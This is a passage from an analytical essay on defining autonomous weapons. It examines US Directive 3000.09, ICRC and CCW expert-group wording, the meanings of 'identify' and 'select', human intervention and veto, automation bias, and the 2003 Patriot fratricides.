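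Some criteria do risk becoming obsolete. Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that AI systems were very unlikely to gain the cognitive abilities required by the 2017 British definition. Language models now carry out loosely worded instructions every day, and people disagree about whether the models understand those instructions. Whether a weapon running on such a model is autonomous under the British definition therefore depends on one's view of machine understanding. But a criterion such as "changes its own target profile after fielding" refers to what the weapon does, so it should remain useful for about as long as "selects and engages targets".

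The comparison with rocket fuel is less convincing. Either fuel can deliver the same warhead to the same place, but two targeting algorithms may pick different vehicles. The United States also says in its submission that the lawfulness of relying on an autonomous function may depend on how well people expect it to perform. That expectation depends partly on the algorithm. So the comparison supports leaving sophistication out of the definition, but not out of the legal judgement about a particular weapon.

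### Definitions that leave out existing weapons

Lundgren and Wood call the American and ICRC approach the "standard" view, and any definition that adds requirements for sophistication a "demanding" one. They object that each added requirement excludes some weapons that most people in the debate regard as autonomous. A strict enough requirement excludes all of them. France said in 2016 that the weapons it was defining did not currently exist. China's 2018 definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started and that would kill regardless of circumstances. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a state gives up little by promising not to build one.

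*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes a database in which Heather Roff recorded about twenty capabilities for each of 284 weapon systems from five major arms-exporting countries. Most "smart" weapons scored highly on moving by themselves and on identifying targets, but few if any could set goals or plan. The survey is ten years old and used only public information, but it suggests that a test as demanding as the ability to plan would have excluded nearly every weapon in service in 2016.

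A treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly and apply its strictest rules only to those that learn in use or attack people. Even if newer weapons are the cause for concern, the definition doesn't have to exclude the ones armies have used for years. Including existing weapons also lets people study what has made some of them acceptable, which is one of the ICRC's reasons for its broad definition.

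The criticism fits the British and French definitions better than it fits Taddeo and Blanchard's, which Lundgren and Wood chose as their main example of a demanding view. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves criticise Britain and France for diverting attention to machines that don't exist. Lundgren and Wood reply that the word "agent" already limits Taddeo and Blanchard's definition to science-fiction machines, because an agent must be able to take responsibility for its choices. Moral philosophers use the word this way, but Taddeo and Blanchard take it from computer science, where fairly simple programs are agents.

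Lundgren and Wood also complain that the restriction to kinetic force leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. The definition does exclude these, but the complaint seems at odds with their other objection, that the standard view is too broad because it could cover a chatbot that spreads propaganda.

### Would learning in use make a weapon unlawful?

Lundgren and Wood's most serious charge is that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes autonomous weapons illegal before any debate about them can start. They rely on two provisions of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Article 51 bans attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit. They argue that nobody could establish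 in advance that a weapon able to rewrite its own program would comply.

Taddeo and Blanchard write that an autonomous weapon "may also" be able to change its own transition rules, so this ability is optional. Elsewhere in the article, they write that autonomous weapons can function without adapting, and that a rule-based system and a learning one both qualify as autonomous.

Lundgren and Wood also argue that the ability to change internal states, which the definition does require, would make a weapon illegal. This seems mistaken. The planning drone changes its internal state whenever it revises an estimate, and a homing missile does so whenever it updates its target's position. If this ability made a weapon illegal, most guided weapons of the past fifty years would have been illegal too.

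Still, Taddeo and Blanchard contributed to the misreading. They fault the American and ICRC definitions for not mentioning the ability to adapt, and in one passage they describe their own definition as if it included that ability. Lundgren and Wood add that when Taddeo and Blanchard later criticize autonomous weapons, they assume the weapons learn during use.

The charge is also too broad for weapons that do learn. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that a review can keep a weapon off the battlefield if its use would be unlawful in all circumstances, or impose conditions if its use would be unlawful only in some. Much then depends on what the weapon learns. If the third drone learns only how far ahead of a moving vehicle to aim, its target profile stays as the lawyers reviewed it, and they might well approve the drone with limits on where the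 unit may fly it.

Suppose instead that the drone adjusts the profile. After several successful strikes on vehicles with hot engines, it gives more weight to heat and less to the outline of a turret, and lorries begin to fit the profile. It is no longer the turret-seeking drone that the lawyers approved. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, if US Army soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the weapon needs a new review. There seems to be no good reason to exempt a change from review because the software made it.

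Some lawyers have proposed repeating the reviews throughout a learning weapon's service. That would eventually catch the altered profile, but perhaps only after the drone had hit a lorry. It would also add a lot of work to a review system that barely functions now, since Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries review new weapons at all. Lundgren and Wood are therefore probably close to right about weapons that learn what to attack.

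They would leave learning out of the basic definition but add it to narrower ones, partly because it identifies weapons that may be worth banning in advance. This is sensible and fits the working definition. "Automated" can describe how a weapon gets from input to output, and "autonomous" can mean that it attacks without anyone intervening. The drone with the heat rule is then both automated and autonomous. Koniar (2024), however, argues in *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that neither the relation between human and machine nor the complexity of the machine has produced a definition fit for regulation.

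### Predicting and testing the three drones

Sophistication still matters a lot to people who have to test a weapon and predict its behavior. All three drones are unpredictable in the broad sense, because their commander doesn't know what is in the box, but they differ in how well anyone can know the process each one follows.

The drone that matches radar signals is the easiest to test. Engineers can play it recordings of military radars, civilian radars and background noise, and note which ones make it attack. They can never test every signal, but the drone's rule is short enough to read, and it always flies the same route.

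The planning drone's rules can also be inspected, but they can produce a vast number of routes. If the drone makes twenty moves in a flight and chooses from four directions each time, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Simulating them all at one per second would take roughly 35,000 years. Engineers therefore have to test a sample, and the ICRC points out that for such systems they may not know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tested. Simulations help, but they only cover situations that somebody has thought to include.

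Image recognition based on machine learning makes the process hard to understand, even if the software is frozen before the flight. Engineers can see which pictures the software labels as tanks, but often not why. The ICRC gives the example of researchers who put small stickers on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system of the kind used in self-driving cars read it as a speed limit. In a war, the enemy would constantly try to cause such errors, whereas on a road they would usually come from a prank or an accident.

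Learning in use also makes test results go out of date. If engineers find that the third drone mistakes a lorry for an armoured vehicle once in a thousand trials, that figure applies only to the software they tested. After a week of flying, the drone's software has changed, and the new version has been tried only in use over the box.

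## Which actions must a weapon perform by itself to count as autonomous?

Automatic steering is not enough to make a weapon autonomous. If it were, the term would cover most military aircraft and missiles in service, regardless of who chose their targets. A search drone can hold its height in a crosswind, steer around a radio mast, point its camera, check its fuel and maintain its data link without help. After a strike, it can film the wreck so that its software can estimate the damage. A piloted version could do all of this automatically too, while its pilot picked every target and fired every missile.

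### The critical functions

In 2014, the ICRC proposed narrowing the question to a weapon's "critical functions", meaning the tasks whose automation raises legal and ethical concerns. It held a meeting of experts that March and spoke at the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May. As Sari recounts, the four original functions were acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2015 the ICRC had cut the list to selecting and attacking, but it had also broadened "select" to include searching for or detecting a target, identifying it and tracking it, as well as choosing it.

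Neither list includes steering, communicating or self-diagnosis. The Swiss delegation told the expert group in 2018 that autonomy itself mattered less than the kind of tasks a machine performs autonomously. In a 2021 paper, the group's chair concluded that a weapon with autonomy only in other functions is not an autonomous weapon.

A weapon that can't steer itself may still be autonomous. Suppose a pilot flies the search drone by hand for the whole two hours, but the targeting software fires whenever a vehicle in front of the camera fits the profile. The drone can't fly a metre unaided, yet it is an autonomous weapon, because the pilot doesn't choose what it attacks. (A pilot who deliberately flew it up to one particular tank would be choosing after all, so even here the line isn't perfectly sharp.)

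Navigation still matters for safety. If a fault carries the drone ten kilometres east, it will search for targets outside the box, among vehicles that its commander never considered. The same fault would be serious in the piloted version, but the pilot might notice the wrong village on the screen before firing. The fault is more dangerous in the search drone because it can fire without anyone looking at the target.

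### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* quotes the older wording, "a human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

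The full definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The search drone therefore still counts as autonomous if a soldier watches it on a screen and can press a stop button. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, explains that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

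The directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A US Senate bill published on GovInfo uses almost the same definition and allows such a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets by itself and point them out to its operator. Under this approach, a drone that finds tanks by itself is autonomous only if it also selects one and attacks it on its own.

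The ICRC's 2026 definition covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". Both definitions name the same two functions and both cover the search drone, but their wording differs. The American words "once activated" and "further" show that people act before the weapon does, whereas the ICRC's shorter phrase, read out of context, could seem to describe a weapon that nobody launched. The American definition mentions only the operator, while the ICRC's refers to human intervention in general, and which people and actions should count is a separate problem. The word "can" also makes the American definition depend on what a weapon is able to do, whereas the ICRC's describes what it does.

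In Geneva, delegations argued much more about the list of functions itself, and about two very short words.

### How "or" and "and" change what is covered

The expert group's first formally agreed conclusion on the subject, in 2019, listed autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" among the essential characteristics of these weapons. A draft of August 2024 joined the three functions with "and", but also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", which might have included software that only recommends targets. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed that clause in November 2024, and his new draft described a weapon able "to identify and/or select, and engage a target". In May 2025 he cut the list to "select and engage". "Identify" returned in December 2025, so a weapon had to be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target,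 and the June 2026 draft kept all three verbs.

Either a person or the machine can identify, select, or engage a target, so there are eight ways to divide the three functions between them. The 2019 wording covers seven, leaving out only the one in which people do everything. The November 2024 wording requires the machine to engage the target and perform at least one of the other two functions, which leaves three arrangements. "Select and engage" covers two, or only one if selecting a target already includes identifying it. "Identify, select, and engage" covers one.

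These criteria classify four versions of the search drone differently. The original does everything itself. The locked drone finds and picks a vehicle but can't fire until somebody sends the code. The third sends its operator a list of matches, and when the operator taps one, the drone finds that vehicle again and attacks it. For the fourth, analysts mark ten specific vehicles on a map, and the drone chooses which four to fire its missiles at.

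| Version of the drone | "or" (2019) | "and/or", then "and engage" (November 2024) | "select and engage" (May 2025) | all three with "and" (December 2025, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything itself | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Waits for approval before firing | covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Lists matches and attacks the one a person picks | covered | covered | not covered | not covered |
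| Chooses among ten vehicles that people marked | covered | covered | depends on the meaning of "select" | not covered |

The 2019 wording is very broad because it uses "or". It covers the locked drone, which can't attack anything until a person acts, and any missile that steers itself to a target its pilot chose, since that missile carries out the engagement alone. States with such missiles therefore had a clear reason to prefer "and". According to the chair's summary of the first session of 2025, which Sari quotes, some delegations wanted "and" to avoid prohibiting or regulating weapons that armed forces already used lawfully. Others thought "and/or" was essential to avoid loopholes.

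Some people seem to have chosen between "and" and "or" without much care. Sari notes that supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although it uses "or". Draft treaty articles that the United States and six other countries submitted in 2023 use "and" in the preamble and "or" in one of the articles.

A definition that uses "and" has the opposite weakness, because a government can take a weapon out of it by handing just one of the functions back to a person. An army could have an operator look at the locked drone's pictures and approve each one within a second, then truthfully say that a human being had approved every target. The 2019 wording would have covered the drone no matter how much that approval was worth.

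### Five meanings of "identify"

The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that a weapon normally has to identify a target before it can select one, so "select" already covered both. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others insisted that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and feared that merging them would make it harder to tell which weapons fell outside the group's remit.

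The ICRC had treated identification as part of selection from 2015 to 2018. It now proposed restoring the word "identify" and defining it as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a target profile. Delegations discussed this wording on the last day of the September 2025 session, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter of the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will. The December draft restored the verb but left out the definition.

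That was unfortunate, because delegations had been using the word in several ways. Sari finds at least five in the group's debates, and the search drone can illustrate each of them:

- Detecting: the drone's camera registers that something stands out from the field around it.
- Confirming: a person has already chosen one particular tank, and the drone recognises that tank when it arrives.
- Matching: the drone compares an object with its stored profile and finds that it belongs to the category "armoured vehicle".
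- Preparing: before the flight, people decide what will count as an armoured vehicle and build the profile.
- Classifying in law: somebody or something determines that the object is a military objective and therefore open to attack.

Sari considers matching to be the dominant sense of "identify", and it fits how the search drone works. But because "and" makes every verb a condition, a government could use the word's ambiguity. If "identify" means to detect, any weapon with a working sensor does it and the verb adds nothing. If it means to classify in law, the search drone arguably identifies nothing, since its software measures heat and outlines and does not assess whether a vehicle is a lawful target. A government could then accept the characterization and maintain that its drone lacked one of the three functions.

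The legal reading is plausible. Some delegations welcomed the verb's return in March 2026 because they thought it strengthened the link with the principle of distinction, which comes close to the legal sense. But matching is the more sensible reading, because under the draft a weapon still counts as autonomous when people have set the characteristics of its targets, and a machine would use those characteristics to find a match. It would still have been safer to define the verb.

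### Who selects the target?

The meaning of "select" is also disputed. The British delegation told the group in 2018 that systems such as Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, can detect a target using parameters that a controller sets, but can't both detect and select one by their own reasoning. In this sense, the search drone doesn't select its targets either.

Sari starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose between alternatives, and looks at how armed forces select targets. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, the alliance's political council approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff locate and describe possible targets, and others check how accurate and recent the information is. A review then determines whether each target is a lawful military objective. Commanders rank the remaining targets and approve some of them,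 and the crew must confirm before striking that they have found the approved target. Each stage removes candidates. When a target turns up unexpectedly, people apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

A weapon could do all, some or none of this work. Sari thinks no weapon currently in the field could carry out the whole process. A weapon that did would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to wider intelligence and the ability to judge how far to trust a source. Even headquarters, with far more data and time, have automated only individual tasks.

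At the other extreme, people choose a specific target in advance and the weapon only has to reach it. A guided bomb that flies to fixed coordinates works this way. So does a missile that homes in on a radar the missile's crew has already chosen, because its sensor improves the aim but doesn't choose between targets.

The search drone belongs in the wide middle ground, where people choose a category of target and the weapon looks for members of it. Sari's real example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures and attacks when it finds a match.

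He classes landmines as weapons that do not select targets, arguing that a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off. This is debatable, since a mine that ignores anything lighter than 10 kilograms does apply a criterion, though a very crude one, and Lundgren and Wood read the usual definition as covering mines. Delegations had a practical reason not to take up the question, because a separate protocol to the same convention already regulates mines.

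Sari concludes from this that people and machines always share the work of selection, even in a truly autonomous weapon. In the strike at 14:40, people chose armoured vehicles as the category, drew the box and wrote the profile, and the machine selected the nearer of two vehicles on the farm track. People and machines also share the work of identification, which begins when somebody writes the profile.

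Whether a weapon can select by itself depends on what "selection" covers. If it covers the whole process, including what people contribute beforehand, the weapon only shares in selection, and the definition might seem to apply to nothing. Sari acknowledges a narrower use, in which selecting means only finding the particular vehicle, and in that sense the search drone does all of it. He objects that this use ignores what people contributed earlier. The American phrase "once activated" resolves most of the difficulty because it limits the question to what happens after launch, when only the machine chooses.

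His point is more useful as advice on what to ask about a weapon. Asking which tasks people finished before launch and which they left to the machine produces a list that engineers and lawyers can check, whereas asking whether the weapon selects targets leads to a dispute over what "select" means. The division of tasks also affects who has to verify that a target is lawful, and when.

Six days before the expert group's final session, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) urged the group to drop "identify" again and return to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. Its main reason was that neither identification nor selection is a separate task that could be handed entirely to people or to the machine. It also argued that the broader reading of "select" would prevent a weapon from escaping the definition because a human made a token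 contribution to one function. Suppose an analyst watches a search drone's pictures and labels warm shapes "vehicle", and the software then decides which of them are armoured, picks one and fires. If the definition used three separate verbs, the drone's owner could claim that a human does the identifying. If selection includes identification, the analyst's labelling is only a small contribution to a task that the machine completes.

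This doesn't settle how large the machine's share has to be. The answer that best fits Sari's argument is that it depends on who determines the specific target. This seems a better test than any list of verbs. The group kept its three verbs but also adopted a very similar test.

### The characterization of September 2026

The expert group's final report is officially dated 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the chair had proposed the evening before to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom for finishing late without missing a deadline. UNODA (2026) lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

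Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, without intervention from its operator, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" so that loss of life results. Lundgren and Wood quote these key words.

Under sub-paragraph (a), a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It doesn't count if the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have determined the specific target, or specific group of targets, that the weapon will engage.

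According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that the group understood "is capable of" to govern everything after it in the paragraph, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a weapon was designed for doesn't matter, and neither does its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use either as a test and had not adopted them.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the system determines what to attack does not qualify, so a weapon that searches for members of a category remains covered.

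The transcript's wording may not be exact, because it was produced by automatic speech recognition and is not an official UN record. At the opening of the session, the chair told delegates that the Secretariat had not checked such texts for accuracy (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). In places the software turned "LAWS", the usual abbreviation for these weapons, into "loss". Still, the substance of the chair's explanation is clear enough, and it agrees with the drafts.

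Suppose an aerial photograph shows six armoured vehicles parked in a quarry, and a commander orders the search drone to destroy those six. She has chosen a specific group, so this use falls outside the characterization even if the drone decides which vehicle to hit first. If she instead orders it to destroy any armoured vehicles it finds in the search area, the characterization covers the drone because she has specified only a category. The distinction depends on how much she knows about what the missiles will hit.

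The case is less clear when the targets move. By the time the drone arrives, the six vehicles may have left the quarry and joined a road full of others, and the drone will have to distinguish the six that the operator chose. According to the United Nations record of a debate early in the final session, Ireland warned that the exclusion created a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther a weapon operates. Ireland, New Zealand and several other delegations were open to a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair's recorded explanation addresses categories but not the passage of time.

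Delegations also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets" because the first wording would require people to determine each target in the group, not just the group. Panama and Colombia also supported that wording, which the ICRC had suggested. South Korea thought the chair's wording would be adequate if everyone agreed on what it meant.

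Bangladesh had a point, because nothing in the chair's explanation limits the size of a formation. If a commander names an enemy brigade and sends a drone to attack its vehicles wherever they are, she has picked a particular formation, but the drone will decide which vehicles belong to it and which of those to destroy. This is hard to distinguish from a search for a category. A sensible lawyer would probably treat it as one, since the chair excluded cases in which the system itself determines the objects of attack. But the chair's spoken explanation gives less protection than wording in the paragraph itself would.

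Changes in the final week weakened the characterization less than some of the provisions around it. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on changes to widely supported text. The final version omits references to ethical considerations and to the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but keeps the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

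### Does the weapon have to be lethal?

The name of the expert group's subject has included the word "lethal" from the beginning, but delegations never agreed on what the word added. Panama argued in the final session that the term has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilian objects as well as civilians, and protects civilians from injury as well as death. By that reasoning, a drone that blinds people or burns a hospital's supplies should be subject to the same rules as one that kills.

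South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the main sentence, because the group's mandate referred to lethal weapons. Ireland objected that this would upset a compromise. New Zealand was also wary and thought any such addition would have to make clear that "lethal" refers to what a weapon can do, since a particular attack might only injure people or destroy objects.

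The drafts' treatment of lethality changed repeatedly over more than a year. The May 2025 text defined "lethal" as able to kill a person. The chair deleted that definition in September 2025 because he considered it unnecessary. The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS kept only a clause under which a weapon still counts if people can use it without loss of life, for instance to damage objects or cause injury. The main sentence of the June 2026 draft didn't mention death.

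The adopted sentence mentions loss of life, so South Korea's side got part of what it wanted. New Zealand got much of what it had asked for when the chair explained that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement. If the search drone destroys an empty radar lorry, nobody dies, but the sentence still covers the drone because the same missile could have killed a crew.

Lundgren and Wood are right that, because of falling debris, the wording excludes very little. It might exclude a drone that can only throw nets over other drones, but perhaps not if the drone works above a crowded street. However, a test based on what a weapon was designed to do would be easier to abuse. The makers of the search drone could insist that they designed it to destroy vehicles, not people, although an armoured vehicle in a war zone usually has people inside. The group was therefore probably right to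 choose the broader condition.

### Too broad, or too many loopholes?

Lundgren and Wood complain that the usual wording is too broad, partly because it covers dogs and soldiers. That part of their complaint applies to the American definition but not to the group's drafts. The June 2026 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components", which excludes living things without a special exception.

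The governments that resisted "or" have a stronger complaint about older weapons, because the rules would apply to whatever the definition covers. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have had states limit these weapons to a defined perimeter, restrict them to military objects and make sure that someone could deactivate them in time or that they would disable themselves. These conditions are reasonable for a drone that searches for targets for two hours. If the definition had included the "or" of 2019, they would also have applied to a missile that a pilot fires at a ship she can see, where a perimeter adds little. The governments therefore had a reason to object beyond protecting their arsenals. The adopted text largely meets that objection by excluding weapons whose specific target a person has determined.

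The fear of loopholes is harder to dispel. Germany told the final session that it preferred a broader characterization to one that was too narrow, and there is a good argument for this. If a definition covers a weapon that turns out to be harmless, negotiators can exempt it later, and the drafts expressly allowed certain types to be excluded. But a weapon left out escapes every rule that depends on the definition, and its owner has no reason to help add it later. The argument against a broad definition is political, since the convention works by consensus and a state that sees its own missiles in the definition can block the whole text.

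Ireland had complained about the exclusion but was prepared to accept the paragraph. Its delegate said it was futile to look for watertight wording before negotiations had begun, and doubted that any existed.

Those negotiations have still not begun. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, agreed only to continue the work for another two years. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the conference left open whether any rules that emerge by 2028 will be binding.

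## What counts as human intervention?

Engineers wrote the search drone's software, technicians loaded its missiles, and an officer chose armoured vehicles as its targets, set its search area and launched it. Every weapon depends on human actions like these. If they all counted as intervention, no weapon could be autonomous, so "human intervention" must refer to a narrower set of actions.

### After activation and before the strike

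The period that matters begins when a person activates the weapon and ends when the weapon uses force. The United States marks its start with the words "once activated". The July 2024 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces, used "after activation" and "without further intervention". By December 2025 the group had dropped both phrases and wrote of no intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging a target. That wording makes it clearer that an operator who tells the search drone to fly lower has intervened in its flight but not in the choice of a target.

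Setting the target profile normally falls outside this period because people do it before launch, but timing alone would be a poor reason for not counting it as intervention. Suppose the officer sends the profile by radio ten minutes into the flight. She has now acted after activation, but she knows no more about the vehicles on the farm track than she did before launch, and she would have sent the same profile if the track had been empty. She has chosen what kind of thing the drone may attack, but not which particular thing it will attack. This is why the expert group's final text still covers a weapon whose target characteristics people have set.

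Permission can be equally general. An army might build a search drone that turns for home unless its operator renews her permission every ten minutes. She would renew it about a dozen times in two hours. This would be a useful safeguard, because she could end the search if she learned that refugees were heading for the search area. But each renewal would only extend the search, not approve a strike on any particular vehicle, so the drone would still be autonomous.

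A homing missile isn't an autonomous weapon if a person chose its target before launch, even though nobody does anything between the launch and the explosion. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, explains that a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its target after a person activates it. People can therefore keep a weapon's attack out of the definition either by determining the particular target before launch or by having the weapon wait for them to approve the target afterwards.

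It also matters whose actions count. The American definition mentions only "an operator". If the search drone had to send its pictures to a legal adviser at headquarters for approval, a very literal reader could say that it attacked without intervention by an operator. It would be more sensible to treat anyone whose approval the weapon needs as an operator. The driver of the lorry doesn't count because he didn't decide on the strike, even though the drone wouldn't have fired if he had stayed at home.

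In the definition of an autonomous weapon, human intervention means something a person on the attacking side does about a particular target after the weapon is activated and before it strikes. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack a target without such intervention.

### Approval, veto and no veto

Suppose three versions of the search drone find the two vehicles on the farm track at 14:40. The first is the locked drone described earlier, which sends its operator a picture and waits for her approval. The second sends the same picture but fires after thirty seconds unless she presses a stop button. The third fires at once, and nobody can stop it.

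Writers on the subject describe the operator as "in the loop" with the first drone, "on the loop" with the second and "out of the loop" with the third. The loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, choosing and firing. If the operator faints, the first drone never fires, but the other two do. If she is awake, she can stop the second drone but not the third.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised category. The first match is loose because the Pentagon also classes many fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, and no one is in the loop after those are launched.

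Under the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the second drone is an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". It is autonomous because it can select a target and attack without further input. The operator can end an attack with the stop button, but this doesn't change the category, which depends on what the weapon requires from her.

The American rules do take the veto into account, but at a later stage, in deciding which weapons need special approval. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised weapons, mainly those that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and only if they select objects rather than people as targets. A supervised search drone wouldn't qualify, because it goes looking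 for things to attack.

American policy does not require a veto for every autonomous weapon either. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, says that the directive does not mandate a person in or on the loop. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene and override when necessary. Work seems to be right, because the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would hardly need a separate category for supervised weapons if every autonomous weapon had to be supervised. That category may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

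Armies can also use a weapon more cautiously than its makers intended. The American company Anduril advertised its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security therefore concludes that a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one. If the approval step is only a setting, the drone is still an autonomous weapon when judged by what it can do. The Department of Defense applies the same test when it decides what to review, so a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally has to go through the senior review for autonomous weapons.

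### Should a real veto take a weapon out of the definition?

There is a reasonable case that it should. Suppose the operator of the second drone has three minutes instead of thirty seconds, a sharp picture, a reliable radio link and no other tasks. She studies the picture, sees a tank, and deliberately doesn't press the stop button. She has judged the target as carefully as someone who sends an approval code. If the strike turns out to be a crime, it would be odd to excuse her because she pressed nothing. Calling one drone autonomous and the other not seems to depend on a detail of the control panel.

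That detail matters a lot when something goes wrong. Suppose the operator misses one picture in ten, because the enemy jams the link or a second alarm distracts her, but recognises every lorry in the pictures she sees. With the first drone, she loses one in ten chances to strike a tank. The second drone attacks one in ten of the lorries it mistakes for tanks. After a strike by the second drone, an investigator would also struggle to tell whether she had let it go ahead or had never seen the picture, whereas the first drone's approval code at least proves that somebody sent it.

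If the definition excluded weapons with a "real" veto, a weapon's classification could also change during a flight. The second drone would fall outside the definition while its link was good, but within it when the drone flew behind a hill and lost the link. Stop buttons are also cheap, so any government that wanted to avoid the rules could fit one and argue for years about whether thirty seconds was enough time to use it.

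It is better, then, to count the supervised drone as autonomous and to have the rules on use give its owner credit for the veto. The label is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the supervision, since an attentive operator with a veto may well protect civilians better than a bored one who approves everything.

### Automation bias

People who work with a reliable machine tend to trust it too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, or automation complacency, and it can turn approval into a formality even when a person has the right and the time to refuse.

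Even a diligent operator can slip into approving targets without checking them. Suppose the first drone's software correctly identifies 99 targets in 100. An operator who approves everything without looking will also be right 99 times in 100. One who studies each picture for a minute can do better in only one case, and she has to stay alert through the other 99 to catch it. As the software improves, she gets less practice at disagreeing with it. She may also reasonably assume that the machine has detected something she can't see.

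Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for this problem in air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use to detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles. They catalogued 28 such systems and studied four that had brought down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft. They found that over several decades militaries had given more and more of the work to machines, and operators had gone from actively controlling the weapon to watching it. Watching is difficult because an operator has too little to do for long stretches and stops paying attention, then suddenly has far too much to do and only seconds to do it in. Many operators also don't understand how the system reaches its conclusions well enough to know when to doubt it.

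Bode and Watts set three conditions for human control to be more than a formality. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around the target, and be able to question the machine's choice rather than over-trust it. The operator must also be able to abort the attack. An operator who approves each of the drone's pictures within a second clearly fails the third condition, but the conditions set no minimum for understanding or time. They are more useful for identifying bad supervision than as part of a definition.

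Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone badly wrong, so their study can't show how often supervision fails. People can also err by disregarding correct information from their instruments, as the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes this to overload and thinks better automation might have prevented it. He also cites an analysis in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and says that human operators made most of those mistakes. A human check is useful only if the person is likely to catch what the machine misses.

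### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The clearest evidence about what an operator can and can't do comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April. Three crew members died in all.

A Patriot battery tracks objects with radar, sorts them into classes such as "aircraft" or "ballistic missile" by how they fly, and displays them as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode its two operators make all the critical decisions about firing. In automatic mode, according to Bode and Watts, the system can open fire without further human action once an operator has responded to a reported threat by setting it to "ready". The operators can veto an attack, but they have only a few seconds. (One description that Bode and Watts quote has a person still making the final launch decision in this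 mode, so accounts of it are not entirely consistent.)

The software classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars and so would have threatened the battery. The crew sent the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for an attack, so they launched. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training had about one minute to make the decision.

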